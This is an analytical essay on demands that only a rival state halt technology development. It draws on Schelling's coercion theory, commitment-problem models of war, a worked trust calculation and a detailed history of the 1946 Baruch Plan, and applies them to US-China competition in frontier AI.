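# Demands that only the rival stop developing: the Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and AI

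## What it means to ask only the rival to stop

A one-sided halt is an arrangement between two states in which one stops developing a technology and the other does not. Here the leader is the state that is ahead and demands or offers the halt, and the rival is the state behind it that could catch up. In the simplest version, the leader demands that the rival stop now, while the leader continues and might stop later. The United States proposed a plan with this order of steps for nuclear weapons in 1946. Since 2024, American companies and researchers have proposed related arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI).

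Much depends on what the leader promises about stopping later. It may set a date for its own halt, or a condition such as working inspections. It may promise only to negotiate, or promise nothing. These deals all look the same on the first day, because the rival has stopped and the leader has not. They differ in what the rival can expect afterwards and in what it can do if the leader never stops.

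### Compellence, deterrence and assurance

The standard vocabulary for such demands comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence," distinguishes brute force from coercion. A state that uses brute force takes what it wants and needs only enough strength to do so. A state that coerces threatens harm until the other side gives the thing up. Because coercion depends on the opponent's choice, the coercer must make complying better for the opponent than refusing and facing the penalty. A state's outside option is what it can expect if it refuses. For a rival in a technology race, that usually means continuing to race. The state making the demand can worsen that option with a threat or improve the deal with a payment.

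Coercion takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Schelling coined the second term in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, because that form had no settled name. Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from starting something, while compellence uses one to make an opponent do something. They differ in timing and in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters others, who can choose whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car moved has a harder task, and must build up so much speed that only the other driver can still prevent the crash.

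A demand that a rival stop developing a technology has some of the character of compellence, even though it resembles deterrence in asking the rival only to refrain. Schelling pointed out that this is true of threats against something an opponent is already doing. The opponent must change its behaviour, the question of a deadline arises, and the side making the threat may have to act first. In a technology race, the rival already has programmes, staff and budgets in motion.

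A compellent demand needs a deadline, and Schelling saw that too little time makes compliance impossible and too much makes it unnecessary. In a technology race, a deadline that falls after the rival expects to have caught up is worth very little. The demand must also make clear what counts as stopping. "None at all" is clear for a discrete activity such as spy-plane flights, but Schelling warned that even "at all" is ambiguous for activities that are complex, ill-defined and hard to observe. Technology development is mostly of this second kind. A state can close a test site in plain view, but there are no clear boundaries between research, manufacturing and civilian use.

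A rival that agrees to stop developing a technology must also keep to that agreement indefinitely, whereas a withdrawal is over once the troops have gone. Schelling argued that when compliance is continuous, the coercer needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or else a threat it can repeat. The coercer must also be able to call off the pressure when the opponent complies, or the opponent gains nothing by complying.

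That last condition is part of what Schelling called assurance, the promise implied in any threat that a state which complies will not suffer the harm anyway. "One more step and I shoot" gives a choice only if it also means "and if you stop I won't". In deterrence, each day that the opponent stays back and nobody shoots is further evidence that the promise will be kept. The promise is harder to believe in compellence. In Schelling's example, an opponent told to move back one mile has to trust that a demand for a second mile will not follow, and little except a long record of keeping one's word can demonstrate that in advance.

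If the rival is to stop first in return for a promise that the leader will stop later, the leader must give two assurances of this sort. It must convince the rival that it will not exploit the halt and that it will eventually stop too. If the rival believes neither, the demand may do harm. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects an attack in any case has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. By the same logic, a rival that expects the leader to try to keep it behind whatever it does has a reason to speed up.

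Leaders can neglect assurance because they may not think of themselves as making threats. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, observes that military professionals understand deterrence well but may resist the idea that their work involves "threatening" others. A government that thinks of its proposal as safety policy could likewise fail to see that it is making a threat.

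### Five ways to arrange a halt

Sequencing means the order in which the parties to an agreement must carry out their obligations. Sorted mainly by sequence, halts fall into five arrangements:

- Both stop at once. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere from the same day.
- The rival stops first and the leader later. Under the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, the United States would have given up its bombs only once a control system was working.
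- The two alternate in small steps. In autumn 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in American short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered within two weeks with cuts of his own.
- Two classes of state keep different rights indefinitely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, forbids its other members to acquire such weapons, and sets no date for ending the difference.
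- Force or defeat imposes the halt. After the Gulf War of 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

The listed arrangements are less distinct than they appear. If a leader promises to stop later and never does, the result is a permanent division: two classes of state with different rights and no fixed date for ending the difference. The rival may not learn for years which arrangement it has joined.

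Alternation, in which the two sides take turns meeting their obligations, is one way to limit that danger. It relies on staging, which means splitting an agreement into steps and completing each before the next begins. Each side then risks only one step at a time and can stop if the other doesn't do its part. But staging alone does not make a deal even-handed, because a plan can put all the rival's obligations in the early stages and all the leader's in the last. The size of the steps also matters, and some technologies are hard to divide into small ones. If a single step would give away most of a state's bargaining power, splitting the rest of the agreement into small steps does little to protect that state.

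Schelling argued that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, so even a halt imposed by force may still need the rival's consent. An air force can destroy a laboratory. But getting scientists to hand over records, or a government to admit inspectors for ten years, requires the losing side to act, so the winner has to return to threats, rewards and assurances. Schelling compared this with arresting a man. An officer can disable him with a blow, but to walk him to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts only while he resists.

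### What can be unequal

People who call an agreement unequal may have quite different complaints in mind, and it helps to separate four of them.

Timing is unequal when the parties accept the same final obligation but must meet it by different dates. The permitted level is unequal when one party's limit is higher than the other's, even if both limits take effect on the same day. For example, two states might agree that one may run ten large data centres and the other six. Legal status is unequal when the agreement sorts states into classes, so that the same act is lawful for one class and a violation for another. Compensation is unequal when the parties receive different things for what they give up, such as money, technology, trade or a promise of protection.

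An offer can be unequal in one of these respects and equal in another. A state that holds back from building a weapon but keeps every legal right to build it differs from its rival in level but not in status. Compensation can also offset the other inequalities, since a state may accept a lower ceiling in return for it. An offer is unequal in all four respects if the rival must stop early, accept a low ceiling and an inferior status, and receive no compensation. A leader that wants agreement can concede on one of them while holding firm on another.

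Terms that are worded equally can also have unequal results. If both states freeze their programmes on the same day and with the same legal status, the leader keeps its lead and the rival accepts a lower level for as long as the freeze lasts. A common ceiling somewhat above the leader's present position favours the rival instead, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop while the rival may continue until it draws level. Both proposals can be described as "everyone stops", and much of the argument over whether a halt is fair is about which of them to choose.

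### Why a leader wants this order, and why a rival suspects it

The question has arisen for AI because the United States is ahead and China is its nearest rival. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Wang also estimated that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute, the computing power used to train and run such models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the compute advantage at about nine to one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to American export controls on advanced chips and to limited capital.

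A leader may want the rival to stop first in order to gain time. A state that is ahead can use part of its lead for testing and security without falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, made a similar case. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure, provided developers used it for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. An American slowdown of that length would use up the whole of a six-to-nine-month lead unless China slowed down too, which makes a Chinese halt attractive. Parrack disputes the premise that the lead is only a matter of months, arguing that American laboratories have so much more compute that they could match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of their chips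 and devote the rest to safety and security. If that is right, the United States could slow down without falling behind even if China did not stop, at least while the American compute advantage lasts.

Distrust gives the leader another reason to want the rival to stop first. If both sides stop and the rival cheats, the leader may not find out until it has lost its lead. Stopping second shifts that risk to the rival. The concern is real for AI, where trust is scarce and, as Scott Singer says in an exchange with Anton Leicht, the science of verification is nascent (Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). But weak verification gives the rival an equally good reason to refuse to go first, since it would have just as much trouble checking that the leader later stopped.

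A leader may also make this demand to gain an advantage, since it becomes stronger militarily and commercially relative to a rival that has stopped, and can bargain from a better position later. Advocates often present this argument together with the safety argument. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead over China both to gain time to manage risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" while also arguing for a slower pace on safety grounds. People can hold both views sincerely, but a leader worried about safety and a leader seeking dominance would make the same demand, so the rival cannot infer the motive from the demand.

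The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay shows how quickly the suspicion forms. Amodei wanted American companies to slow down too, and wrote that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. But he also called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. The foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke of fearmongering and, in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), called for "open and inclusive" development. President Donald Trump had said the day before that "whoever wins AI, wins", which probably did not reassure Beijing.

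Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to compute. In Schelling's terms, this approach lacks assurance. The chip restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they give Beijing no reason to agree to anything if they will stay in place whether or not China cooperates.

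China's refusal need not be permanent. Singer attributes the reaction to present geopolitics and thinks Beijing's position may well change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Some advocates of a slowdown would also reverse the order of steps and pause before negotiating. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

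## Why the side asked to stop first usually refuses

A rival that stops first usually does so in return for the leader's promise to stop later. While the rival waits, the leader pulls further ahead, so by the time the leader is due to stop, the rival has less power to enforce the deal than when they signed it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides would like fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that side from doing so.

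### How stopping shifts power to the leader

The standard account comes from research on the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that because war is costly for both sides, there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. He asked what keeps rational governments from reaching it. One obstacle is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, which it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Another is that no higher authority can hold states to their agreements.

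Fearon's model of preventive war explains the second obstacle. In each period, a rising state makes a demand, and a declining state accepts it or fights. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak, and it can offer to leave the declining state everything in dispute for now. But it cannot bind itself to keep that offer later. Both governments know that once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state will accept without fighting. If the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses from war, even a very generous offer today is too little, and the declining state fights. It may do so even if it doesn't expect an attack because, as Fearon put it, it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

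A technology race has a similar structure, with continued racing in place of war. Racing is expensive and may be dangerous, so a deal that both sides prefer may well exist. But when only one side stops, its own concession causes the shift in power. Fearon discussed this case too, as bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wished to avoid.

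This argument holds even if the leader is honest. In Fearon's model, governments understand each other's motives perfectly but mistrust each other because of the incentives they will face later. A president may sincerely promise to stop in five years, but a successor, or the same president facing a much weaker rival, would still have a reason to carry on.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. In his simplest case, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight whenever

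Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make a state fight. The more destructive the war would be, the larger the shift a state will accept without fighting.

This is one reason a race for very powerful AI worries people who know this literature. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. The conclusion depends on how large and sudden the expected shift in power is. A country that expects a new technology to add a few points of economic growth has much less reason to fear being second.

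### How much trust the rival needs

Suppose the winner of a race gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. The rival thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, so refusing the deal, its outside option, is worth p = 0.3 to it. If it stops and the leader then breaks its word, the rival has to resume from further behind, and its chance of winning falls to p′ = 0.1. If the leader keeps its word, the deal is worth s = 0.5 to the rival. Let q be the rival's estimate of the probability that the leader will keep its word.

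Stopping is then worth q × s + (1 − q) × p′. The rival accepts if this is at least p, which means

q ≥ (p − p′) / (s − p′) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what the rival loses if the leader cheats. The bottom is the whole difference to the rival between a kept promise and a broken one. With these numbers the rival must think the leader at least as likely to keep its word as to break it. Changing the terms of the deal changes the answer a good deal:

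| Case | p | p′ | s | Trust needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long first stage | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Small first step | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 20% chance that racing ruins both | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Less generous deal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A long first stage requires more trust from the rival, because if the leader cheats, the rival is left almost out of the race. Even a suspicious rival might agree to a small first step, since it would lose very little by taking it.

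The risk of ruin for both sides makes stopping more attractive, because they avoid it only if both keep the deal. If the leader breaks its word, the race and its danger resume, so both p and p′ fall by a fifth. The figure of 0.38 applies if the rival considers ruin no worse than losing. If it considers ruin as bad as winning is good, the trust it needs drops to about 0.26. Two governments that agree about the danger therefore need considerably less trust.

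The timing of a benefit also matters. Suppose the leader adds a benefit worth 0.1. If it promises to provide the benefit at the end, s rises to 0.6 and the rival needs trust of 0.4. If it provides the benefit at the start and the rival keeps it whatever happens next, the trust needed falls to 0.25. The benefit could be money, trade or access to the leader's technology. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have modelled access to technology.

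The value of q depends on the leader's incentives rather than its goodwill. If the prize stays fixed at 1, the leader in the original deal gets 0.5 by keeping its word and can expect 0.9 by breaking it. The rival can work this out too, and may also wonder why a leader with a 70% chance of winning would offer half the prize. The offer makes sense only if racing has large drawbacks for the leader, or if an agreement makes the total worth more than 1. Otherwise the rival should expect a smaller s, which raises the trust it needs, or suspect that the leader doesn't intend to share the prize.

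The example counts only what the rival itself receives, so a deal that left both sides better off but widened the gap between them would pass the test. A government concerned with relative gains might still refuse it. The example also leaves out prestige. A government may find it humiliating to stop on another's orders, even when the terms are good.

Domestic politics can also lead a government to refuse a deal that would benefit the country. In one of Powell's models, the faction in power chooses to fight, even though fighting leaves less to share, because victory would improve its chances of staying in office. A government that has tied its standing to winning a technology race could refuse to stop for a similar reason.

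The example also assumes that the rival stops. A rival that plans to keep a secret programme running would lose less from a broken promise, so its p′ is higher and it needs less trust to sign. The leader will suspect this and ask for intrusive inspections. Those inspections would make the halt more complete, which would leave an honest rival more exposed if the leader cheats.

### Small steps and the last step

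Small steps limit what the rival risks at any one time. They also let it build up trust in the leader, since each promise the leader keeps gives the rival some reason to believe the next.

There is also formal support for small steps. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where each transfer changes the odds in any later war. As long as the odds change smoothly with the territory, the states never fight, because there is always a concession small enough that the state making it prefers it to war.

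A state can avoid war and still end up badly off, however. If small transfers change the odds a great deal, the weaker state in Fearon's model makes a long series of concessions and ends up wholly or nearly eliminated. If transfers affect the odds less, the concessions lead to a stable division. Something like the first outcome can happen in the numerical example, where a rival that gives up 0.02 ten times, with nothing in return, goes from a 30% chance of winning to a 10% chance. The first step requires trust of 0.09. The tenth, from 0.12 to 0.10, requires only 0.05, because the rival has so little to gain by refusing. A government that judged each step separately could make all ten concessions. To avoid this, it has to make each step conditional on the leader having matched the previous one.

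Matching concessions still leaves a problem at the end, because whoever takes the final step does so after the other side has delivered everything it promised. If that step is for the leader to shut down its own programme, the leader can refuse. A rival that foresees this may hold back its own last concession, which gives the leader less reason to make the one before, and the same reasoning can apply to every earlier step. Negotiators can reduce the problem by leaving only something minor to the end, or by writing an agreement with no end date so that each side always has something to withhold.

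With some technologies, the last step cannot be small. Powell showed that bargaining can fail when a single transfer makes power jump, as control of a mountain pass or a river crossing might. In his model, war is certain only if the jump is large, again at least 25 points if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. Going from no nuclear weapons to a few plausibly produced a jump of that size, and the Baruch Plan put the surrender of the American bombs near the end. It is less clear whether AI has such a threshold. If capability grows fairly steadily with compute, the parties could divide a halt into many modest steps, but they could not divide the decision to forgo a single advance that would let one side's systems take over most AI research.

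### Why threats often fail to change the answer

A leader whose offer is too weak may add a threat. Suppose the leader threatens harm worth 0.1, such as sanctions, if the rival refuses, which lowers the value of refusing to 0.2. If the rival is sure that stopping would spare it the harm, the trust it needs falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But if it expects the sanctions whatever it does, every outcome gets worse by the same amount, so even a fully believable threat leaves the trust it needs at 0.5.

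The political scientist Reid Pauly has studied this problem in disputes over nuclear weapons programmes. Brown University's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises an article in which he treats assurance as a neglected kind of commitment problem. Fearon's declining state fears what a stronger opponent will demand later, while Pauly's target may doubt that complying will spare it even the punishment now threatened. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible can make its promise of restraint less credible.

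Pauly gives three reasons why a state might suffer punishment after complying. The coercer may have several demands and keep up the pressure over the others. It may have allies or domestic opponents who can punish the state independently. Or the concession may reveal something that prompts new threats. South Africa's leaders faced the first problem in the 1970s and 1980s. They believed that conceding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions because the same pressure also targeted apartheid.

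Each problem has a partial remedy. A coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, show that it controls potential spoilers, and share what it already knows with the target. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration made clear that it was bargaining over the nuclear programme, not missiles or foreign policy. Governments seem to give such assurances little thought. Pauly found that US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

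In the four cases he studied in detail (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), Pauly found that concessions most closely followed increases in the credibility of assurances. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and one episode is partly a counterexample. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 after the American invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to assure it. But the concession was only partial, and Iran moved the programme underground and into activities that were easier to deny.

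Larger samples also suggest that military strength helps a challenger less than one might expect. Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. Targets complied in full in 87 (41.4%). The rate was 36.2% when the challenger spent more on its military than the target and 59.6% when it did not. States with nuclear weapons that threatened states without them succeeded in only 6 of 33 episodes (18.2%), compared with 45.8% of all other episodes.

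These are simple correlations, as Sechser noted, and do not show that strength causes failure. Strong states may get many easy concessions without an explicit threat, or they may make more ambitious demands. The data also do not suggest that credible threats are useless, since challengers that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded half the time, compared with only 12.5% for those that did neither. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) expect a large nuclear advantage to help and find that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time. Their study also considers wars, while Sechser left out wartime threats, so the two studies' success rates are not directly comparable.

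In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argued that states refuse threats to protect their reputations, because giving in teaches others that they can be pushed and so harms them later. The state making the threat could compensate for this with side payments or smaller demands, but military strength contributes to information problems that make this harder. Sechser's *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) found that threats succeed more often when the state making them is constrained from making new ones. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) likewise argues that the credibility of such a state's assurances depends on its power and its reputation for restraint.

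This applies to one-sided halts because a leader in technology becomes less constrained as its lead grows. The leader could offset this by limiting the advantage it gains from the rival's halt, for example by slowing its own programme while the rival is stopped. That would raise p′, so the rival would need less trust to stop. Fearon made a similar point about rising states, which may have reason to give away or limit some of their new strength if that keeps others from attacking.

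### When the rival has little to lose

The case for refusing depends on the rival giving up something valuable by stopping, and a rival that is far behind may have little to give up. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.05, falling to 0.01 if it stops and the leader cheats, while a kept deal is still worth 0.5. Accepting is then worthwhile if the rival sees at least about a 0.08 chance that the leader will keep the deal. In an extreme case in Fearon's 1996 model, a sufficiently weak state gives up its sovereignty without a fight because it would almost certainly lose a war and suffer for it. If this is right, a leader should make its offer while the rival is still far behind.

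But the leader has little reason to offer half the prize to a state that poses no challenge. If it offers 0.1 instead, the trust needed rises to about 0.44, nearly as much as in the original example. Weak states also have reputations to protect. Fearon gives Finland and the Chechens as examples of those who may choose a losing war to show that they are hard to subjugate.

A better version of the argument is that carrying on can be more dangerous than the rival thinks. By late 2023 Iran was a threshold state, close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that its programme invited the attacks it was supposed to deter and left the country less secure. Brown University (2026) reported in March that American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A state in that position should value refusing less than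 its technical progress alone would suggest. Yet Iran had also accepted limits in 2015, under an agreement that the United States later abandoned, so its experience gives little reason to stop either.

The argument from weakness fits China's position in AI poorly if China is only six to nine months behind, as Dan Wang estimates. It fits better if the American advantage in compute makes China's chance of winning much lower than that gap implies, and if Beijing believes this.

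## How the Baruch Plan ordered its steps, and why Moscow refused

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and the plants to make more. Its rival, the Soviet Union, was several years behind. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch, President Harry Truman's negotiator, presented an American plan for the international control of atomic energy to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Once the plan was fully in effect, no state would have been allowed to make its own atomic bombs, but most of the steps before that would have burdened the Soviet Union more than the United States.

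The Commission had twelve members, the eleven states then on the UN Security Council plus Canada. Its founding resolution told it to work "by separate stages". Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for a committee of the US House of Representatives, traces that phrase to a declaration that the United States, Britain and Canada made in November 1945. At a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow the following month, the Americans pressed the Soviets to accept it too. The Soviets agreed mainly in return for a provision that tied the Commission closely to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Six months later Baruch kept the stages but proposed that no member be able to veto punishment for atomic violations. Soviet officials could easily have seen this as an attempt to take back a concession they had just won in Moscow.

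### What Baruch inherited and what he added

Most of Baruch's plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the State Department released in March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible for the report. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its board of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Because making nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes and making it for bombs involve the same work until a late stage, the consultants concluded that inspecting national plants would not be enough. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run everything dangerous, from uranium mines to large reactors. If any government then ran such a facility itself, other states would know at once that it had broken the rules.

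A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, giving other states time to respond, by war if necessary. Acheson and Lilienthal accepted that the plan was only a warning device, and argued that absolute security was impossible.

The consultants initially wrote almost nothing about timing, except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Acheson's committee made them add a section on stages. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its troops home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in a single step, the Soviets would be stronger. Acheson wanted to use the early stages to find out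 whether other countries would cooperate. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out in detail to show Americans where they would stand if another country betrayed them. The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the report, but they did as the committee asked.

Even then, they fixed only the Authority's first step, the survey. Acheson wrote in his covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage. The plan did not require it to stop when the Authority opened, or at any other specific time.

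Baruch's main addition was punishment for violators. He thought a year's warning was too little and feared that it might be as short as three months, so he asked for penalties for five kinds of violation, including possessing a bomb, wilfully interfering with the Authority's work and seizing one of its plants. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed penalties because they considered them politically unworkable at the time. Truman approved both the penalties and the limit on the veto.

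The limit on the veto reversed Washington's position. The Truman administration had supported the veto when the UN Charter was negotiated, because it would not let others order American forces into action. The change also probably would not have achieved much. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the veto probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction if the agreement broke down would be a threat of war.

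The Baruch Plan was harsher than the Acheson-Lilienthal Report on punishment, but the two hardly differed on the order of steps. Zaidi and Dafoe criticise Baruch for demanding a survey of Soviet resources first, yet the earlier report had already called control over raw materials an essential prerequisite for everything else. It had also set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The Cohen-Pasvolsky Plan, which the State Department drew up in December 1945, had a looser order, in which a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes presented that plan to the Soviets in Moscow.

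### What each step would have cost

In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the treaty would specify the stages, or at least a way of moving from one to the next, but he did not set out a timetable. Readers have to infer the order from the conditions he attached to each part.

| Step | The Soviet Union would give up | The United States would give up | When |
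|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and control of raw materials | Secrecy about its uranium and thorium, then control of the ore | The same, while keeping its bombs and plants | Among the Authority's first tasks |
| Atomic Development Authority | The right to run dangerous plants and do weapons research | The same right, along with its existing plants | In stages after ratification |
| Inspection | The privacy of a closed country | Some industrial and military secrecy | From the survey onwards |
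| End of bomb-making | Any chance of building a bomb | Its production of bombs | Once control and punishments were working |
| Disposal of existing bombs | Nothing, since it had none | Its stockpile | On terms left to the treaty |

Baruch wanted the Authority to find out where all the world's uranium and thorium lay and to bring them under its "dominion". He argued, correctly, that nobody could plan production fairly without this knowledge. But the Soviets would have had to reveal closely guarded secrets before the Americans revealed anything comparable. The locations of a country's mines would also help an enemy choose targets, and only the United States had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington would have given up so little in the early stages that it could abandon the plan partway and lose almost nothing.

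Control of the ore also determined when the Soviet Union would have to stop. Baruch set no separate date for Soviet weapons work to end. But nobody can build a bomb without uranium, so an Authority that controlled the supply could have halted the Soviet programme well before American production ended.

The Authority would next have taken over the dangerous plants and gained the sole right to research atomic explosives. Both countries would have lost the same legal right, but only the United States had large plants to hand over. It promised to give up control "to the extent required by each stage". It would also share its knowledge in stages. During the talks, it would disclose only what other delegations needed to understand its proposals. It would share more once governments had ratified the treaty, and the Authority would get the full know-how for producing atomic energy only when the United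 States stopped making bombs.

This step would also have given the Soviet Union some protection, but only late in the process. The consultants and Baruch both wanted the Authority to spread its plants around the world, so that no country would have an advantage if the system collapsed. The Soviet Union could then have seized the plants on its soil and, by Baruch's estimate, made a bomb within twelve months. During the transition, however, every working plant would still have been in the United States, and the consultants assured their American readers that a breakdown at that point would favour the United States. The Soviet Union would therefore have been most exposed in the early stages, when it had seen the least evidence that the Americans would keep their word.

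Baruch also asked for "adequate ingress and egress" for the Authority's staff. This was a much larger concession for the Soviet Union, a closed police state, than for the United States, where much was already public. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said such inspection could not be reconciled with state sovereignty.

The United States nevertheless had a good technical reason to put inspection before disarmament. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) found that the secret manufacture of bombs was itself almost impossible to detect. Inspectors had to catch a violator earlier, while it was accumulating nuclear fuel. If the United States had destroyed its bombs before anyone was inspecting the mines and plants, it could not have known whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

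Bomb-making would stop only after three conditions were met: governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, the system was in effective operation, and the punishments were in place. Groves privately thought that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. In 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant had told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. If both estimates were right, the United States could have signed Baruch's treaty and kept its bombs for about as long as it could expect to be the only country that had them. The Soviet Union would have spent the same years giving up the means to build its own.

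### The missing promise to destroy the bombs

Baruch was vague about existing bombs. He proposed that governments dispose of them "pursuant to the terms of the treaty", but no treaty existed. Many people took this as a firm promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) still summarises the plan as an American guarantee to eliminate the entire stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

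The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation to the Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, record a discussion with American military representatives in New York on 22 August 1946. Admiral Richmond Turner reminded the others that the United States had made "no definite commitment" to destroy its bombs. The public seemed to think it had, which Turner considered dangerous, and he wanted a final opinion from the Joint Chiefs of Staff before anyone made such a commitment.

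Turner also recalled how the stages had become important in Washington. The UN resolution said the Commission should work by stages, which could have meant simply that it should discuss one subject after another. When the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg saw it, he insisted on a clarification. Byrnes then explained that the stages applied to setting up the Authority itself, and that they should be designed to assure "a balance of security among the participating nations". Vandenberg's concern mattered because the Senate would have to approve any treaty. Baruch told the meeting that both Vandenberg and the Democrat Tom Connally had been most emphatic about stages.

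The people at the meeting disagreed about what to do with the bombs. General Matthew Ridgway thought the United States should dispose of them only after all nations had proved their good faith through every stage. John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, replied that Washington could not decide this alone, and that the treaty would have to set the conditions and specify who would judge whether states had met them. General George Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the United Nations. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's deputies, suggested that the bombs pass from American trusteeship to a UN force and then be destroyed. Hancock admitted that the delegation had not decided whether any atomic bombs should exist.

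Kenney also suggested that the UN's Military Staff Committee check whether the conditions had been met. He saw an advantage in this because the committee reported to the Security Council, so the veto would remain. Eberstadt thought this was a very good idea. It did not strictly contradict Baruch's position, since Kenney was talking about certifying stages and Baruch about punishing violations. But under Kenney's arrangement, the United States could have used its veto to delay having to give up its bombs.

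None of this proves that the delegation was acting in bad faith, since its officials had not settled the question and were reluctant to bind a later government. But a rival that suspects no lie may still refuse because the leader has left itself free to decide later. Soviet diplomats could see from Baruch's speech, without reading the minutes, that the United States had done this.

The minutes also show how little room there was for bargaining. Hancock said the delegation did not intend to compromise on its basic principles, although he had carefully avoided the word "compromise" in public. Groves wanted the talks to show the world that the American plan was fair and that the Russians had been given every chance to accept it. If they refused, the United States could count on support for whatever it did next.

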